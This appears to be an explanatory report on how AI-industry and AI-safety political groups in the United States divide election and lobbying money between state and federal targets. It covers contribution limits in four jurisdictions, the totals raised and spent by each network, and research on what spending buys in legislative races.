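# State versus federal targets for AI safety political spending in the United States

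## Two levels of government and the routes by which money reaches them

Political spending on artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States targets the state and federal governments, both of which can regulate the companies that build AI. People who want stricter rules and companies that want lighter ones therefore have to decide where to spend their money. A campaign in a state capital usually costs much less than one in Washington, but Congress can override state laws.

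States have a general power to legislate for the safety and welfare of their residents, and they can apply it to companies that do business within their borders, wherever those companies are headquartered. California used this power in 2025 to pass SB 53, which requires developers of the most capable AI models to make safety disclosures and report incidents. New York's governor signed a law on the same subject, the RAISE Act, that December.

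Congress has only the powers listed in the Constitution, but one of them, the power to regulate commerce among the states, easily covers an industry that sells nationwide. A valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, which is called preemption. Federal agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them, and courts can strike down rules that exceed those powers, so an agency needs authority from a statute to displace a state law.

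Two loose camps spend money on these questions. The safety camp consists of groups and donors that want stronger safeguards on advanced AI. It includes the Public First network, which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, helps fund. The industry camp consists of companies, investors and their groups that want light rules or a single national rulebook. Its main spenders are Leading the Future, a super PAC with affiliated groups, and the technology companies Meta and Google.

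*The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) instead includes Anthropic's gifts in its total of more than $180 million in industry money for the 2026 midterms. Comparing published totals for the two camps therefore requires checking how each source classifies Anthropic's money.

### The routes

The most direct route is a gift to a candidate's own campaign. The candidate controls the money, and it buys more television time because broadcasters must offer candidates, but not outside groups, their lowest rates in the weeks before an election. Federal law limits these gifts tightly. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers federal campaign finance law, set the individual limit at $3,500 per election in its *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025). Primary and general elections count separately, so one person could give a candidate for Congress $7,000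 over the cycle, as Inside Political Law explained in *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025). Those limits ran to November 3, 2026. The FEC adjusts them for inflation in odd-numbered years, so new ones are due in early 2027.

Corporations may not give money to federal candidates, but a company can sponsor a political action committee (PAC), which collects voluntary donations from people such as the company's employees and passes them on to candidates. An established corporate PAC may give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. Meta has run one since 2011.

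Political parties are a more useful route for donors than they were a year ago. An individual may give $44,300 a year to a national party committee. Each party has three of these with separate limits (the national committee and the campaign arms for the Senate and the House), so an individual may give $132,900 a year to one party's ordinary accounts. Federal law capped what a party could then spend in coordination with its candidates until June 30, 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled that the caps violate the First Amendment. The FEC summarised the decision in *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026). A donor still cannot use a party to get around the limit on gifts to a candidate, because a gift earmarked for one candidate counts against that limit. This is a real drawback for someone who cares about a single issue, since the party chooses which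 races to support based on winning seats.

Miles, Rothbloom and colleagues, lawyers who advise political donors, predict in *NRSC v. FEC* (2026) that the ruling will bring parties more money but that super PACs and nonprofits will stay popular. One reason is that the ruling did not change the limits on individuals and left corporations free to fund outside organizations, as Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026) notes.

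The best known of these outside groups is the super PAC. It may raise unlimited sums from individuals, corporations and unions and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it must name its donors in public reports. It may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Uncoordinated spending on advertising, mail or canvassing for or against a candidate is called an independent expenditure.

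State elections have their own committees under state law. In California, a donor may give at most $9,800 a year to a committee that contributes to state candidates, but any amount to a committee account that does not, according to the Fair Political Practices Commission's *State Contribution Limits and Voluntary Expenditure Ceilings*. In New York, businesses and individuals may likewise give any amount to independent expenditure committees, according to a 2024 guide on the legal news site JD Supra.

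Many of these groups are called "527s". Section 527 of the federal tax code covers all political organizations, including super PACs and candidates' committees, but "527" usually means a group that is not registered with the FEC, often because it works on state races. Meta has set up two such groups to support state candidates who share its policy priorities. One works in California, and the other is the American Technology Excellence Project.

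A 501(c)(4) is a nonprofit that may lobby without limit and do some election work, usually without naming its donors. It can also give to a super PAC, which then discloses the nonprofit's name but not the people who funded it. Critics call this "dark money". But gifts to a 501(c)(4) are not tax-deductible, whereas a donor in the top bracket who gives $1 million to an ordinary charity can save roughly a third of that in federal tax. Ordinary charities may lobby only a little and may not take sides in elections.

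Lobbying means paying people to persuade officials already in office. Neither level of government limits how much can be spent on it, and corporations may do it as long as they register and report. It is also the main way to influence an agency, since nobody elects agency staff.

### Limits and disclosure in four jurisdictions

State rules on political contributions differ from federal rules and from one another. California lets corporations give to candidates on the same terms as individuals. Texas sets no limit on contributions from individuals but bans them from corporations, according to the Texas Ethics Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions about the 2026 Elections*. New York allows both individuals and corporations to contribute but sets low limits for both. Hamilton County's *2026 Contribution Limits for New York State* lists the current figures, which are based on the state election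 law that the New York State Senate publishes under *Contribution and receipt limitations*.

| 2026 elections | Most an individual may give one candidate | May a corporation give to candidates? | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Congress | $3,500 per election ($7,000 for primary and general) | No, but it may sponsor a PAC | Candidates, parties and PACs report donors and spending to the FEC |
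| California Legislature | $5,900 per election ($11,800 for both) | Yes, up to the same $5,900 | Public reports name donors, with faster reports for large sums near an election |
| New York Legislature | Senate: $5,000 per election ($10,000 for both). Assembly: $3,000 per election ($6,000 for both) | Yes, within a total of $5,000 a year for all recipients | Candidates and committees report to the State Board of Elections; limited liability companies that give must also name their owners |
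| Texas Legislature | No limit | No, but it may run its own committee | Reports give donors' names and addresses, plus job and employer for larger individual donors |

California and New York differ more on corporate giving than the corporate column suggests. California elects 100 legislators in each two-year cycle, all 80 members of the Assembly and half of the 40 senators. A company could give the maximum to one candidate for every seat, in both the primary and the general election, for a total of $1.18 million. In New York the same company could give only $5,000 a year, because the statute that the New York State Senate publishes as *Political contributions by certain organizations* caps the yearly total rather than each gift. The Business Council of New York State, in *NYS Campaign Contribution Limits* (2022), advised members that money for independent expenditure committees does not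 count toward the cap, and that each subsidiary has its own $5,000 limit if it is a separate legal entity. California adds the gifts of affiliated companies together.

Texas bars businesses, nonprofit corporations and unions from giving to candidates, so neither Meta nor an incorporated safety group can write a check to a Texas legislator. But Bolder Advocacy's *Texas Campaign Finance and Ballot Measure Guide* (2014) described independent spending by corporations as unlimited, subject to reporting. The state's current rules, listed in Justia's *Texas Administrative Code*, include an affidavit for committees that pay for such spending with corporate contributions. This route appears to be open, though a company would want more recent legal advice.

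New York gives legislative candidates public money that multiplies small local gifts, which neither Congress nor the other two states do. The New York State Senate's *Payment of public matching funds* sets the match for participating candidates at $12 per dollar on the first $50 a resident gives, $9 per dollar on the next $100 and $8 per dollar on the next $100. A $250 gift therefore brings in another $2,300. City Limits reported that only gifts from inside the district qualify, and that an Assembly candidate must first raise $6,000 from 75 residents and a Senate candidate $12,000 from 150. State law caps the public money at $175,000 per election for Assembly candidates and $375,000 for Senate candidates.

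New York's public matching program favors small gifts from a candidate's own district. An Assembly candidate with a competitive opponent could reach the $175,000 cap on matching funds with $19,250 from 77 residents giving $250 each, while a $3,000 gift from outside the district, the largest allowed, earns no match. Residents' gifts above $250 also earned no match until the fiscal 2026 state budget made the first $250 of any resident's gift up to $1,050 eligible. *Fair Elections for NY Responds to Final FY 2026 Budget* opposed that change. The next budget put $116.1 million into the program, according to the Brennan Center's *New York State Budget Fully Funds Small Donor Public Campaign Financing*.

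### What the rules mean for a donor

Corporations cannot give to candidates for the U.S. House, but they can give a candidate for the California Assembly up to $5,900 for the primary and another $5,900 for the general election. Meta gives directly to candidates in states that permit it. California's limit on individual contributions to a state legislative candidate is also well above the federal limit, although the office is smaller.

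None of these sums is large compared with what the two camps have spent. An individual can give a congressional candidate at most $7,000, and any further money has to go to a party or an outside group. For state legislative candidates, the limit is $11,800 in California, and in New York it is $10,000 for the Senate and $6,000 for the Assembly. Texas sets no limit on what an individual can give a candidate. Direct gifts therefore mostly buy goodwill and early help, while the larger sums go through committees that spend independently, which the law treats about equally permissively at both levels. Contribution limits do little to settle whether a large donor should prefer a state or Washington.

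California also allows unlimited contributions to committees that campaign on ballot measures, which let voters pass laws themselves. There are no federal ballot measures.

Enforcement also differs, at least for now. The FEC needs four commissioners to act, and it has lacked them since May 1, 2025. NOTUS, in *The FEC's Investigation Backlog is Growing*, counted two commissioners in office and 195 pending enforcement matters as the 2026 primaries began. The law remains in force and the Justice Department can still bring criminal cases, but the commission cannot write rules or enforce them (Garrett 2025, Congressional Research Service). Disclosure reports still appear, but the civil check on whether a super PAC is really independent of the candidate it supports has weakened.

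That may change soon. *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that a Senate committee sent two nominees to the full Senate on December 1, 2026. If the Senate confirms both and the two sitting commissioners stay, the FEC will have exactly four commissioners.

### Measuring what the money buys

Cost per unit of influence can be used to compare state and federal spending. It is the amount of money needed to raise the probability of a stated policy outcome by a given amount, such as one percentage point, compared with what the probability would be without the money. The outcome has to be specific, such as "A federal law requires outside testing of the most capable models by 2029" or "Congress does not override California's law before 2029". "More friends in the legislature" is too vague.

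Nobody can observe that difference, so people use dollars per seat won or dollars per vote cast instead. Both are easy to calculate from disclosure reports and election results, but both can mislead badly. Suppose one group spends $500,000 on a candidate who already had a 90% chance of winning, and another spends $500,000 on a candidate in an even race. If both candidates win, each group has spent $500,000 per seat won. But the first group's money can have raised its candidate's chance of winning by at most ten percentage points, while the second group's might have raised its candidate's chance by far more.

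Helping a candidate win a seat also may not change the law. The winner might have voted as the donors wanted without the spending, or may sit on a committee that never handles an AI bill. One vote is a larger share of the 80 in the California Assembly than of the 435 in the U.S. House, but a bill in either chamber still has to pass the other chamber and be signed. Counting seats also misses some influence. Legislators who see a super PAC defeat a colleague may become more careful about opposing its donors, and a lobbyist can get a clause rewritten without winning an election.

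Dollars per seat is a reasonable measure for comparing similar races, such as two Assembly primaries in the same year. It is least useful for comparing seats in the California legislature with seats in Congress, because they carry different powers and Congress can override state laws.

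## How industry and safety groups have divided their money

Estimates of how much AI money was raised for the 2025–26 election cycle differ by more than a factor of two. The Tech Oversight Project's *Election 2026* (2026) listed 17 committees that had raised more than $237 million and spent more than $54 million by mid-June 2026. Two months later, Jenkins's *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026) cited $107 million raised and $55.5 million spent. Those figures cover federal races and come from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker by the technology writer Molly White. The Tech Oversight Project also uses tax filings and other public records, so it can include groups that work only in the states. By the week of the election, White had counted $79 million in federal spending across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in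 South Carolina* (2026).

Press accounts often mix money pledged, money raised and money spent. A pledge is a promise or a budget, and a group can announce one before it has the money. Money raised has reached an account, but a network that moves $5 million from one of its committees to another can appear to have raised it twice. For a super PAC, money spent usually means independent expenditures on particular races, which leaves out salaries, polling and gifts to allied groups.

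### Leading the Future

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with $100 million promised by backers including OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026 it announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, and news stories have repeated that number since.

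FEC records support a little over half of it. Leading the Future reported to the FEC that it took in $50.3 million in 2025, and it took in another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026. Transformer's *Leading the Future* (2026), part of the AI politics publication's tracker of FEC data, gives a total of $75.5 million through March. Four people gave almost all of the money. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. OpenAI itself is not a listed donor.

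The super PAC seems to have raised little after March. It had about $51.1 million at the end of that month and sent $20 million to its affiliates over the next three months. According to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, it still had $31.5 million at the end of June, about what would have remained without new large gifts. In late November, Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, White's page on the network, still listed only $75.1 million for the lead committee. Two affiliates had raised about $750,000 more from outside donors, for a total of just under $76 million. White's page gives a combined figure of $80.8 million, apparently because that figure includes a $5 million transfer between two of the committees as new money.

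That leaves about $64 million of the $140 million unaccounted for in FEC reports. Some of it may be pledges. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) attributed a total of $125 million to FEC filings, but that is the amount the group said it had raised by the end of 2025, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The super PAC's FEC report for the same date showed $50.3 million.

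Leading the Future's operation probably keeps some of its money in groups that do not file with the FEC. NOTUS reported that the whole operation had $70 million in cash at the end of 2025, including $39.3 million held by Leading the Future itself. Its two federal affiliates had received only $10 million from it by then and had raised little on their own. If the $70 million figure is right, the groups that do not file with the FEC held roughly $20 million.

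Build American AI, the network's 501(c)(4), most likely holds the money. It announced a $10 million campaign for a national framework on AI. Common Dreams reported that it has opposed state-level rules and urged Congress to adopt a framework that the White House published in March 2026. Little of its money is visible, NOTUS explained, because a nonprofit can run ads that name a candidate and discuss the candidate's record on AI, and it generally has to report only annual totals to the tax authorities as long as the ads avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat".

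Spending on federal races is much clearer. By late November the network had reported $37.3 million in independent expenditures on 50 races. Think Big, its arm for Democratic candidates, spent $18.5 million of that, and American Mission, the Republican arm, spent $16.3 million. The other $2.5 million came from Building the Future, a committee that supports pro-data-center candidates and started running ads in mid-October. Half of the total supported Republicans and 28% supported Democrats. The remaining 22%, or $8.2 million, paid for the campaign against Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act and then ran for Congress.

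Separate arms for each party let the same donors pay for messages that would clash if one group ran them. Koltai, who analyzed more than 300 online video ad campaigns, found that Think Big praised a Utah Democrat for fighting "MAGA" while American Mission promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior", and that neither ad mentioned AI. Public First's super PACs are also split by party and tailor their ads in the same way.

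Leading the Future has also spent some money on state races. It pledged $5 million to support Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman, in Florida's race for governor, and spent $800,000 on Ty Masterson in the Republican primary for governor of Kansas. It endorsed 18 Republican legislative candidates in eight states as well, though an endorsement need not involve spending. If it kept the Florida pledge in full, the two governor's races cost about $5.8 million, or 13% of the network's combined spending on state and federal candidates. Its transfers through March were in the same proportion, with $20 million going to its federal super PACs and $3 million to American Mission Florida, a state committee. State filings could raise the state total, but not substantially unless the network has spent heavily in races that nobody has reported on.

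Stan reported that Leading the Future finished the cycle with just over $20 million in the bank. It can carry that money into the next election or give it to allied groups.

Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) supported by the White House adviser David Sacks, announced a $100 million push and planned to score members of Congress on their support for President Trump's AI agenda. But Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no record of the group spending directly on federal elections or giving to a federal PAC. Its visible work consisted mostly of YouTube videos and social media posts.

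### Meta and Google

Meta's election committees work only on state races. The company was prepared to spend $65 million on state candidates this cycle, in California, Illinois, Texas and elsewhere, according to a New York Times report that Jenkins cites. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous tracker, listed four Meta committees in June. The American Technology Excellence Project had $45 million and Meta's California committee had $20 million, which together make up the $65 million, but both were dormant. Forge the Future was active in Texas races and Making Our Tomorrow in Illinois. Meta may well be funding those two from the same $65 million, so adding their receipts to it could count some money twice.

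Meta and Google also created California Leads, a $10 million super PAC for candidates to the California Legislature. Google is therefore also a state-level funder, though its known commitment is much smaller than Meta's.

The companies' share of this $75 million is harder to determine. In August the Tech Oversight Project estimated that more than $20 million in AI money had gone into state races, mostly from Meta and Google. Alabama, California, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, Ohio, South Dakota and Texas received most of it. But two months earlier, the anonymous tracker had listed only $1.9 million in expenditures by Meta's committees. The tracker's data ended before the summer and may have missed state filings, which could explain some of the difference. The two figures may also define spending differently. If the $20 million includes money that donors gave to state committees but the committees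 had not yet spent, California Leads could account for half of it.

The national trackers cannot provide a firm total for Meta. Transformer's tracker relies entirely on FEC data, according to *About This Tracker*, while state committees report to state agencies. A firm total would require combining filings from California, Illinois, Texas and every other state where Meta was active, then removing the transfers between its committees.

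### Public First and Anthropic

On the safety side, most of the money passes through Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) led by two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. Its goal was to raise $50 million, and in June 2026 it said it had raised $80 million. Anthropic had given only $20 million by then, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). If the group's figure is right, undisclosed donors must have supplied the other $60 million or so. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July, which would bring the total to about $100 million.

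FEC reports cover less than half of this total, but at least half of Leading the Future's $140 million. The main evidence that much of the money had arrived is Carson's statement in April that the group had more than $50 million in cash.

Public First Action finances three super PACs that do report. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and Public First PAC collects money and passes it to the other two. By December 1, Jobs and Democracy had made $18.5 million in independent expenditures and Defending Our Values had made $7.9 million, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). Together they spent $26.4 million, about 70% of what Leading the Future's network spent on independent expenditures, so the two sides were closer in disclosed spending than in disclosed fundraising.

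More than half of it, $15 million, supported Bores. Citation Needed's *Public First* shows that White's tracker had a lower figure for him, $13.2 million, in late October, months after his primary. The two trackers may treat amended or duplicate reports differently. Defending Our Values spread its money much more widely, across ten candidates, and spent no more than $1.5 million on any of them.

The three super PACs raised $29.7 million through September, not counting transfers among themselves. Public First Action supplied $24.3 million, about four-fifths of the total. Most of the rest came from individuals who work in AI. Transformer's *Public First* (2026) lists gifts of about $1 million each from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Peter Lofgren, a member of its technical staff. Anthropic employees gave that committee about $3.2 million in all, and people at Google DeepMind,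 OpenAI and the University of California gave most of the rest.

Anthropic attached a condition to its corporate gifts, but accounts differ on whether it covers state elections. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* says that Public First Action may not use the original $20 million to "influence federal elections". Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes a ban on using Anthropic's money for elections in general. Under either account, the group can spend the money on lobbying and public education at the federal or state level. Under Transformer's narrower account, it could also spend the money on state races, such as those for the California Assembly or governor of Florida.

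The condition can also be used to estimate how much other donors contributed to the group's federal campaigning. In the spring, Transformer reasoned that at least $5.5 million of Public First Action's money had come from donors other than Anthropic, because the group had given that much to its super PACs. By the end of September, the group had given them $24.3 million. If the July gift carries the same condition, other donors must have provided at least that amount.

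But the condition separates Anthropic from the election spending less than it might seem to, because a nonprofit that needs $20 million for lobbying and $20 million for elections can pay for the lobbying with restricted money and save its unrestricted money for the elections. White's tracker describes the whole network as funded chiefly by Anthropic, and notes that critics suspect the company of favoring rules that would help its business.

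Very little is public about the rest of Public First Action's money. Of the roughly $100 million it appears to have raised, $24.3 million had reached its federal super PACs by September 30. The other $76 million or so could have gone to issue advertising, lobbying at either level, state elections, staff or savings. In July the group announced $15 million to support a dozen Republican members of Congress, but by December Defending Our Values had reported $7.9 million in independent expenditures for the whole cycle. At least $7 million of the $15 million therefore went unspent or paid for something else, such as issue ads by the nonprofit.

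In the one known case of state campaigning by the safety side, Public First ran ads for Donalds in Florida that cited his apparent opposition to federal preemption of state AI laws, Jenkins reported. Leading the Future had pledged $5 million to the same candidate. Jenkins doesn't give the cost of Public First's ads or the safety side's total spending on state races.

### Smaller safety committees and individual donors

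Several smaller committees joined Public First in supporting Bores. By early June, You Can Push Back had spent $1.9 million and Dream NYC about $582,000, according to Transformer's *NY House District 12 Primary*. The final amounts were higher. Jenkins reported that three AI-focused committees together spent nearly $19 million supporting him. Jobs and Democracy spent $13 million of that, so the other two spent more than $5 million.

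Guardrails Alliance arrived late and is much smaller. Two Democratic operatives founded it in June 2026 to directly oppose Leading the Future, with backing from union members, AI safety researchers, and current and former OpenAI employees. John O'Farrell, a former general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, also contributed. The group spent $285,000 on Bores and had nearly $400,000 in cash at the end of June.

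Individuals also give directly to campaigns, and Anthropic employees had made 56 contributions to Bores's by early June. Federal law limits the size of each contribution, so even dozens of them total far less than one large donation to a super PAC. Transformer linked several people who gave to Public First's super PACs in early 2026 to the Bay Area's AI safety community and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct giving to where it does the most good.

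A similar network could be active in state races without appearing in any national total. California's database, for example, records each gift to a state legislative candidate with the donor's name and employer. Transformer's tracker matches donors to AI companies by employer, but only for federal contributions. Until someone does the same with state records, nobody can say how much safety-minded donors have given to state legislators.

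### The ledger

Transfers within a network make up most of what its smaller committees receive, so the "raised" column counts only money from outside each network.

| Organization | Pledged or budgeted | Raised from outside its network | Spent on federal races | Spent on state races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Industry side** | | | | |
| Leading the Future | $100M at launch | $75.1M in FEC records; $140M across the network by its own account | None directly | $0.8M in Kansas |
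| Think Big | – | $0.5M | $18.5M | No national figure |
| American Mission | – | $0.25M | $16.3M | No national figure |
| Building the Future | – | None by September 30 | $2.5M | No national figure |
| American Mission Florida | $5M from the network for Donalds | No national figure; $3M came from Leading the Future | – | No national figure |
| Build American AI | $10M campaign for a national framework | Not public | Not public | Not public |
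| Innovation Council Action | $100M | Not public | None found by Transformer | No national figure |
| Meta's four committees | $65M | $65M listed in June | – | $1.9M by June; later total uncertain |
| California Leads (Meta and Google) | $10M | No national figure | – | No national figure |
| **Safety side** | | | | |
| Public First Action | $50M goal | $80M by June, by its own account, plus $20M from Anthropic in July | $24.3M, through its super PACs | Ads for Donalds, cost not public |
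| Jobs and Democracy PAC | – | $1.3M | $18.5M | No national figure |
| Defending Our Values PAC | – | $0.2M | $7.9M | No national figure |
| Public First PAC | – | $3.9M | None directly | No national figure |
| You Can Push Back | – | No figure | $1.9M by early June | No national figure |
| Dream NYC | – | No figure | $0.6M by early June | No national figure |
| Guardrails Alliance | – | Nearly $0.4M in cash at the end of June | $0.3M | No national figure |

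The $24.3 million listed for Public First Action funded most of its super PACs' spending, so adding it to their totals would count the same money twice. Figures for federal spending end in late November or on December 1 unless the table gives another date. Most figures for the super PACs' receipts end on September 30.

### How each side splits its money, and why

The industry side allotted somewhat more than a third of its announced money to state races. Leading the Future's own total of $140 million, Meta's $65 million and California Leads' $10 million come to $215 million. About $81 million of that was for state races, nearly all of it from Meta and Google. Actual spending may have favored federal races more. If the Tech Oversight Project's figure of $20 million for state races is right, the states received about a third of the industry's disclosed election spending. If Meta's committees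 kept spending as little as they did in June, the states' share was much lower.

None of the main spenders is close to this average. Leading the Future put about an eighth of its money into state races, while all of Meta's super PAC money went to state races.

Leading the Future explains its choice by saying it wants Congress to pass one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told Jenkins that a national framework could protect people while fostering innovation, and that states could not easily achieve this "in piecemeal fashion". WYSU (2026) reported that an early ad against Bores warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". The group's leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, also say that fast development and light regulation are crucial to competing with China.

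Moffatt has also defended the group's state endorsements, saying that "States play a critical role in getting this right". That position can be reconciled with the group's campaign to move AI policy to Washington. State legislatures can keep passing AI laws until Congress acts, and a group that dislikes those laws benefits from having allies in those legislatures.

Meta says it aims to back candidates who share its policy priorities but has said little else about its reasons, and neither Meta nor Google answered Jenkins's request for comment. The simplest explanation is that states have led on AI regulation for the past three years, so a company that wants to shape the rules it already faces has to work at the state level. The spending also protects Meta if Leading the Future's plan fails and Congress does not preempt state laws, since the company will then need sympathetic legislators in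 California, Illinois and Texas.

Almost all of the safety side's traceable election spending went to federal races. Public First's super PACs spent $26.4 million on them, and the other committees that backed Bores added more than $5 million. The known exception is the advertising for Donalds. Safety donors may have spent more in the states than these figures show, because the public can't see how Public First Action used about three-quarters of its money. If it spent a large part of that on state lobbying or state candidates, the split between federal and state spending could be close to even. If it saved the money or spent it on issue ads about members of Congress, the federal share could be above 90%.

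Public First Action's stated position would justify spending at both the state and federal levels. The group says it "strongly supports the work of state and local legislatures" on AI and opposes federal attempts to "freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards". That opposition gives it a reason to spend on Congress even if it cares mainly about state laws, because Congress could override them. Its position is also compatible with a national law that replaces state rules, provided the federal safeguards are strong enough.

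The Bores race is hard to assign to either level for the same reason. Both networks spent more on it than on any other race. It accounted for 22% of Leading the Future's federal spending and 57% of federal spending by Public First's super PACs. FEC records count all of that money as federal, but Leading the Future targeted Bores because of a law he had sponsored in Albany, and state legislators elsewhere could see that sponsoring a similar bill might hurt them if they later ran for Congress.

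## What spending buys in state legislative elections

Outside spending on California legislative races has grown several times over since 2020. Local News Matters put it at $34 million that year, counting industries and unions with regular business at the Capitol. By mid-October 2026 it had passed $100 million, more than in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Big Tech and Big Business are spending millions to block progressives* (2026). The final figure was probably close to $137 million, since *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that two new tech-backed committees spent $41 million together, or 30% of all independent expenditures on legislative races.

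### What a seat costs

Outside groups spent an average of about $1.4 million on each of the 100 legislative seats listed in *2026 California General Election Results* (Hense, 2026), in addition to the candidates' own campaign spending.

Few seats cost close to the average. CalMatters found that outside groups concentrated on closely divided districts where a Democrat faced a Republican, and on safely Democratic districts where two Democrats with different politics faced each other. These same-party contests occur because California sends the top two primary candidates to the general election regardless of party.

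The primary in Assembly District 67, which covers parts of Orange and Los Angeles counties, cost far more than most. In the eight weeks before the vote, interest groups spent $9.2 million to promote Mark Pulido, a city council member, and attack Ada Briceño, a labor leader. Wolffe reported that most of the money came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. Pulido's campaign spent another $600,000. Getting him through the primary cost $9.8 million in total, before any spending on the general election.

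New York's public matching program gives a rough idea of what an ordinary campaign costs there. The maximum match, plus the small local gifts needed to get it, totals about $194,000 per election for an Assembly candidate and about $416,000 for a Senate candidate. Candidates can raise more privately, and a super PAC can multiply the cost of any race it enters, so a hard-fought seat may cost much more.

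Legislative races cost less in most other states than in California. The States Project, which works to elect Democratic legislative majorities, raised $100 million for races nationwide and was the top funder in nearly every competitive chamber, according to its *2026 Election Results* (2026). Outside groups spent more than $100 million in California alone.

Congressional races usually cost more than state legislative races. In elections from 2018 to 2022, the average U.S. House winner's campaign spent about $2 million to $3 million, and the average Senate winner's campaign spent well over $10 million, according to OpenSecrets. Those totals exclude outside spending. According to Stan's figures, AI super PACs alone spent an average of about $1.2 million per congressional seat in the races they entered in 2026.

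But some U.S. House primaries are cheap. The Texas Tribune reported that American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, spent about $747,000 supporting Chris Gober for an open seat in Texas. That was nearly half of all ad spending on Gober's behalf, so the total was probably about $1.5 million. Gober won the nomination.

### One seat as a share of its chamber

Each seat carries a larger share of a smaller chamber's votes, so a donor can pay more for it and still get the same share per dollar. The last column below shows the price at which a seat in each chamber would give the same share per dollar as a $1 million U.S. House seat.

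| Chamber | Seats | One seat's share | Equivalent price |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. House | 435 | 0.23% | $1.0 million |
| U.S. Senate | 100 | 1.00% | $4.4 million |
| California Assembly | 80 | 1.25% | $5.4 million |
| California Senate | 40 | 2.50% | $10.9 million |
| New York Assembly | 150 | 0.67% | $2.9 million |
| New York Senate | 63 | 1.59% | $6.9 million |

In District 67, $9.8 million went toward one of the Assembly's 80 seats, or about $7.8 million for each 1% of the chamber. At $2.5 million, the middle of the range for winners' own spending, a House seat costs about $10.9 million for each 1% of the House. By this measure, even an extraordinarily expensive Assembly primary cost less than an ordinary winning House campaign. Gober's primary cost less than both, at about $6.5 million for each 1% of the House. At California's average of $1.4 million in outside money per seat, 1% of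 the Assembly costs only $1.1 million, excluding the candidates' own spending.

These prices are useful for checking whether a state seat is as cheap as it appears, but they are calculated as if spending could change the result in every seat. Most seats are safe, and the few where money might change the result attract other donors, who push up the price. An average across all 80 seats therefore understates what the next winnable one will cost.

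They also treat every legislator as equally powerful. In Texas, House Speaker Dustin Burrows and Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who presides over the Senate, have listed data center development among their priorities for the 2027 session. A new member has no comparable control over the agenda. Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that new members of Congress may have little influence over policy, because PAC spending does not determine who gets senior positions. The same is true of state legislatures. A committee chair who can kill a bill without a vote may matter more than several ordinary members, and a donor usually cannot make someone a chair by helping them win one election.

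A seat's value also depends on party control. A seat that gives a party its majority is worth far more than 1/80 of the chamber, while one that adds to an already large majority may be worth less. Democrats have a large majority in California, so donors there mostly compete over which Democrats hold the seats.

### Whether money changes who wins

Candidates who spend more tend to win, but this doesn't show that spending wins elections, because donors like to support likely winners. Researchers need a case where spending changed for a reason unrelated to candidates' chances. The Supreme Court provided one in January 2010, when it ruled in *Citizens United v. FEC* that governments cannot restrict independent political spending by corporations and unions. Twenty-three states had to drop their bans on such spending, while the other 27 had no bans to drop. If election results then changed differently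 in the two groups, the new spending is a plausible cause.

Klumpp, Mialon and Williams (2012) estimated in *Money Talks*, an early version of their study, that the *Citizens United* ruling raised a Republican's chance of winning a state legislative race by two to three percentage points. The published version, *The Business of American Democracy* (2016), put the increase at about four points in state house races overall and ten or more in several states. It also linked the estimates to evidence of heavy corporate spending in those states.

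A second team compared the same 23 and 27 states and measured seats instead of individual races. The Monkey Cage's *How Citizens United gave Republicans a bonanza of seats* (2017) reported that Republicans' average share of seats rose by five percentage points and their share of the vote by three to four.

These are large effects for a change in campaign finance law. If a party's chance of winning each race in an 80-seat chamber rose by four percentage points on average, it could expect to gain about three seats, mostly in close districts. But Republicans also won many legislatures in 2010, and states drew new district maps soon afterward. If either helped Republicans more in the 23 states than elsewhere, the comparison would overstate the ruling's effect.

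The results are also of limited use to an AI donor. They measure what happened when a whole class of spending became legal, so they can't show how many seats another $1 million would win. And they concern Republicans beating Democrats, whereas much of the tech money in California supported one Democrat against another.

Research on television advertising suggests why state races might respond more to money. Political scientists compared advertising and results in more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018. To separate the effect of ads from the strength of the candidates, they looked at neighboring counties in the same state but different television markets, which are usually similar but see different numbers of ads. Compared with presidential races, one additional airing moved two to four times as many votes in races for governor and Congress, and 10 to 19 times as many in races for other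 statewide offices, such as attorney general and treasurer.

Voters know little about candidates for these lesser offices, so an ad is more likely to tell them something new. The researchers found much less evidence that the ads worked by changing which party's supporters turned out. Ads should also be persuasive in legislative races, because the candidates are often even less well known, but the study did not include any of those races. Television is a wasteful way to reach an Assembly district, though, because a Los Angeles station broadcasts to dozens of them and a campaign pays for viewers who can't vote in its race. Legislative campaigns therefore rely more on mail, canvassing and online ads.

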